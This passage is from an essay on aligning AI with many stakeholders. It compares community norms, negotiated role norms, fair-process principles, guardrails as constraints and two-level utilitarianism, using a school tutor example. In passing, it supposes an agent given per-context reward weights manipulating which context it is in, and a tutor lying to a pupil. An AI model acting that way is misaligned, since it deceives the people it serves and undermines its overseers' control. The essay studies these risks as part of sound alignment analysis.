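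The framework also assumes some agreement. *Appropriateness*, Moore and Gottlieb's slides for a Stanford course, quotes a reader's objection that people with different objectives can live together only "so long as we are all aligned on what exactly is appropriate". This overstates the problem, because members of opposing parties can pass laws without sharing values if they accept the legislature's procedures. The father could likewise accept the school's decision while disliking its rule. But he might also reject the procedure, and then the framework offers no further way to persuade him.

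Communities can also have bad norms. If the staff at a school think bullying is a normal part of growing up, a tutor that learns from their approval may tell the boy to toughen up. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilize bad behavior. That is one reason to limit what communities can customize.

### Negotiating norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely more on agreement than on custom. They want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate standards for the role it fills. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants, allows the user's values to change but doesn't manipulate them, and may refuse to help harm others. When a choice is hard, it doesn't present one option as the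 best. It would explain to Nora what careers in law and music involve, then leave the choice to her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single objective function for a limited system in settings where people readily make tradeoffs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they reject applying that function in every other setting. They also think that RLHF often follows role-specific norms already, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than what they personally want.

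The agreement must also be fair. One account requires only that everyone gain compared with a fair starting point. A more demanding account, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences might favor building one, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto.

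Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several responses to the possibility that people won't agree at all. A designer can use the norms that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. If a system has little effect on others, each side can run its own. Failure to agree is most dangerous when systems harm others, and in those cases Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least settle on minimum safety standards. The boy and his father can't solve their problem with separate tutors, so the designer would have to predict the bargain they would strike. That prediction depends on what each could get without a bargain, just as Nash welfare depends on its zero point.

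Still, people can probably agree on norms more easily than on a scale for every possible consequence. People who weigh privacy and safety very differently might all accept that the tutor should warn a pupil before reporting anything. A set of norms is also much less for a machine to learn than everyone's preferences.

Separate roles are harder to maintain once one system works in many settings. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) points out that AI agents keep information, use tools, delegate tasks and act over many steps. A family's assistant might answer messages from the boy's school, book his medical appointments and manage his father's calendar. If it learns about the bullying from a school message, it has to decide whether the norms for schools, clinics or families apply. Developers could give it different reward weights for each context, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this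 might give it an incentive to manipulate which context it is in.

### Treating claims fairly

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticize two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Neither is enough to determine what a system should do when it affects several people. A tutor told to be helpful, for example, still needs a way to decide whether to help the boy it teaches or his father. Both targets also give too little weight to the need to justify the system's actions to the people they affect. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. They say these principles can be complete and still vary with context.

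A fair process may produce a rule for weighing people's interests. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI, some without knowing what position they would occupy. Those participants were more likely than the ones who knew their position to choose principles that gave priority to the worst-off, and more likely to endorse that choice on reflection. The difference came from greater concern for fairness, not from politics or attitudes to risk. Many participants therefore chose a form of aggregation through a fair procedure.

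Treating claims fairly can also require judging how strong they are. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, adopts John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, somebody has to decide whether the boy's claim to privacy is stronger than his father's claim to know. Comparing their claims differs from comparing their welfare, since a person can have a strong claim to something that adds little to their happiness. But it is still a comparison between people, so a designer who rejects all such comparisons can't make it.

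### Hidden tradeoffs

Defenders of a single objective can argue that all three proposals implicitly trade people's interests against each other. A rule that makes the tutor report violence gives the father some of what he wants at the boy's expense, even if nobody assigns explicit weights to their interests.

Written norms may not even show where values are weighed against each other. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026), a substantial portion of the judgments used to train models concern cases where the stated principles conflict or don't favor either reply. Someone has to interpret the principles, and many of the resulting choices become visible only in the model's behavior after release, so an audit based on a fixed set of replies can miss them. Two schools could therefore adopt the same confidentiality rule and get tutors that treat parents differently.

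The strongest version of the objection is that local tradeoffs can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a town's school gives parents' interests three times the weight of teenagers' interests, while its clinic does the reverse. The school considers having its tutor send parents summaries of their children's conversations. The clinic considers having its assistant stop telling parents about their children's appointments.

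| Change | Teenagers | Parents | Total under the local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| School sends summaries | −2 | +1 | −2 + 3 × 1 = +1 |
| Clinic stops telling parents | +1 | −2 | 3 × 1 − 2 = +1 |
| Both changes | −1 | −1 | |

Each institution approves its change because the weighted total rises. Yet teenagers and parents both end up 1 unit worse off than if neither institution had changed anything.

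A single set of weights would prevent this. The school's change passes only if parents count more than twice as much as teenagers, and the clinic's only if parents count less than half as much, so both can't pass under the same weights. A smaller difference in weights can cause the same problem. Suppose the school weighs parents at 1.2 times teenagers and the clinic weighs them equally. The school would accept a loss of 1.15 to teenagers for a gain of 1 to parents, and the clinic would accept a loss of 1.02 to parents for a gain of 1.05 to teenagers. Together, these changes leave teenagers worse off by 0.10 and parents by 0.02. We should expect such cases from Harsanyi's theorem, which ties respect for unanimous preferences to one fixed set of weights.

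The example assumes that the same people use both institutions. If the school and the clinic were in different towns, some teenagers would lose 2 and others would gain 1, so the losses and gains would fall on different people. The example also assumes that each group's gains and losses can be added across the two settings, so that a unit at school matters as much to a teenager as a unit at the clinic. Concluding that both groups lose doesn't require comparing teenagers with parents, although setting the local weights does, so rejecting interpersonal comparisons doesn't answer the objection.

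### Whether the inconsistency matters

One reply is that gains in different parts of life don't add up. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that goods such as money, public office and medical care should each be distributed by their own principles, and that success in one sphere shouldn't bring advantages in another. For example, a shorter wait for surgery doesn't compensate someone for an unfair trial, and a system that treated the two as exchangeable would misrepresent both.

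This works well for trials and votes, but less well for the school and the clinic, which both deal with what parents are allowed to know about their children. The objection also doesn't need units. If teenagers and parents would each rather have neither change than both, making both changes leaves each group worse off by its own judgment. Someone who believes in separate spheres could still say that a court shouldn't trade a fair rule for a better hospital, even if everybody wanted the trade.

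Another reply is that people care about how an institution makes decisions as well as the results. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI systems to public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions that affect many people. People seem to have good reason to accept these decisions if democratic institutions oversee them and the decision-makers can give reasonable justifications, which also allow people to challenge the decisions. A teenager who can challenge the school's rule may have less to complain about than one under a better rule that nobody can question.

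Good procedures may help to correct the loss, but they don't remove it by themselves. Teenagers and parents would each gain 1 unit if both changes were undone, so both groups would have a reason to agree to it. But somebody first has to notice the combined effect, which neither the school nor the clinic can see from its own records. Polycentric governance could help if, for instance, a town council had authority over both. Overlapping authority doesn't guarantee that anyone will look, though, and AI systems could make many such trades before anyone did.

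Inconsistency may also be necessary to get people's consent. The school's parents accepted one weighting and the clinic's patients another, and perhaps neither group would have accepted a compromise that covered the whole town. If imposing one caused a dispute that left each group 3 units worse off, it would be better to keep the separate weightings and accept a loss of 1. Different rules also allow experiments. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar case for letting overlapping authorities give AI systems different legal rights and responsibilities, because this leaves room for experiment and compromise.

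The replies show that inconsistent weights can be worth accepting, but the objection still has force. It is strongest for a single agent that serves the same people in many settings, because the agent's losses accumulate and nobody separately consented to each set of weights. A designer could check for combinations of decisions that leave every group worse off. This would require some estimate of each group's gains and losses, but not a ranking of every outcome.

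### Guardrails as constraints

All the local versions of a model might share safety guardrails without sharing an objective, because a constraint divides options into permitted and forbidden ones but doesn't rank the permitted ones. A defender of single objectives could still call the guardrails a shared objective, and we could write them as a function that gives every permitted option 1 and every forbidden option 0. But maximizing that function wouldn't determine whether the tutor should keep the boy's secret if both choices were permitted.

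Kazeev and Phan (2026) develop this distinction in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They think AI should pursue competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Without such limits, a model adapted to a place where bribery is ordinary might help people arrange bribes. Negotiation might not prevent this, because the parties could agree to norms that permit it. The limits are constraints rather than terms in a sum. Suppose the tutor could protect the boy by promising secrecy and then secretly telling his father. A system that weighed honesty against results would lie if the benefit were large enough, whereas a constraint rules out the lie whatever the benefit.

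Constraints are harder to distinguish from objectives when a system has to act under uncertainty. A rule that forbids any risk of serious injury would make the tutor report every conversation about a fight. If the tutor must instead report whenever the chance of serious injury reaches 5 percent, then in cases right at that threshold it breaks nineteen confidences unnecessarily for each one that involves a real danger. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much privacy to give up for safety, though only for this kind of case.

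Constraints can also conflict. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as the fallback when no useful answer satisfies them all, since a system that declines a request tells no lies and breaks no laws. Refusal works better for prohibitions than for duties. If the tutor has a duty to protect children as well as to keep confidences, declining to act may violate the duty to protect. Training can also turn a constraint back into part of an objective. If a developer enforces a guardrail by subtracting points from a reward, a large enough reward for something else can outweigh the penalty.

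Shared guardrails impose some values on everyone, even though they don't amount to a single objective. Leibo and colleagues defend widely shared condemnations, such as those of war crimes, as practical ways to protect coexistence, not as timeless truths. But even guardrails that seem neutral may reflect their designers' culture. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) finds this problem in its own method for scoring how models handle disagreement. The method has to decide which reasons count as "principled", so a framework meant to respect many perspectives can impose a single one. The question of legitimacy therefore also applies to whoever writes the guardrails, but they make fewer decisions than a company that set every tradeoff would. A ban on helping people make biological weapons also leaves communities much more freedom than a complete ranking of outcomes would.

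### Utilitarianism without a utilitarian machine

A utilitarian can accept nearly all of these designs. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. In everyday life, people should follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, because they lack the time, knowledge and impartiality to calculate well. At the other level, which Hare called critical thinking, they choose those principles by total preference satisfaction. A utilitarian can therefore judge schools, laws and AI norms by total welfare while the tutor just follows its rule.

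Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give utilitarians several reasons not to have an AI do the utilitarian calculation itself. Planning for everyone's preferences is computationally intractable, and decentralized methods such as markets can sometimes do the same job with exponentially less computation. A rule other than summing stated preferences may also serve people better. For example, everyone might prefer to give copyright holders a veto once they understood its benefits and drawbacks, even if most users would vote against it.

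Both sides can favor undoing the changes that hurt everyone at the school and the clinic, but they still disagree about changes that help some people and hurt others. Suppose a different reform would benefit teenagers by 3 units and harm parents by 1. A two-level utilitarian would see the net gain of 2 as a reason to adopt it, once any effects on trust and future cooperation had been counted. A contractualist, who judges rules by whether they can be justified to each person, would ask whether parents could reasonably reject it, and might require teenagers to offer something in return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a concern for good consequences could justify negotiated norms, but they value such norms because people needn't agree on which consequences are better.

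Officials might also choose the tutor's rules to maximize welfare but tell families that the rules express a fair agreement. The families would then not know the real reason for the rules. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. A utilitarian can avoid the charge by publishing the standard, but then the parents who lose 1 unit will know that their loss was accepted because others gained more. Contractualists say the parents may reject that justification.

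The disagreement would matter more in practice if AI systems got much better at estimating welfare. Hare's reasons for following simple principles are mostly about human limitations, and a machine might have fewer limitations. A utilitarian who opposes direct optimization only because it would go wrong should support it once it became reliable and safe from abuse. Someone who thinks power must be justified to each person would still object. A society could also move toward direct optimization gradually, without anyone building a utilitarian machine. If a city let an AI system measure everyone's welfare each month and rewrite the rules for its tutors and clinics accordingly, the city as a whole would be maximizing a single objective even though each tutor still followed a rule.
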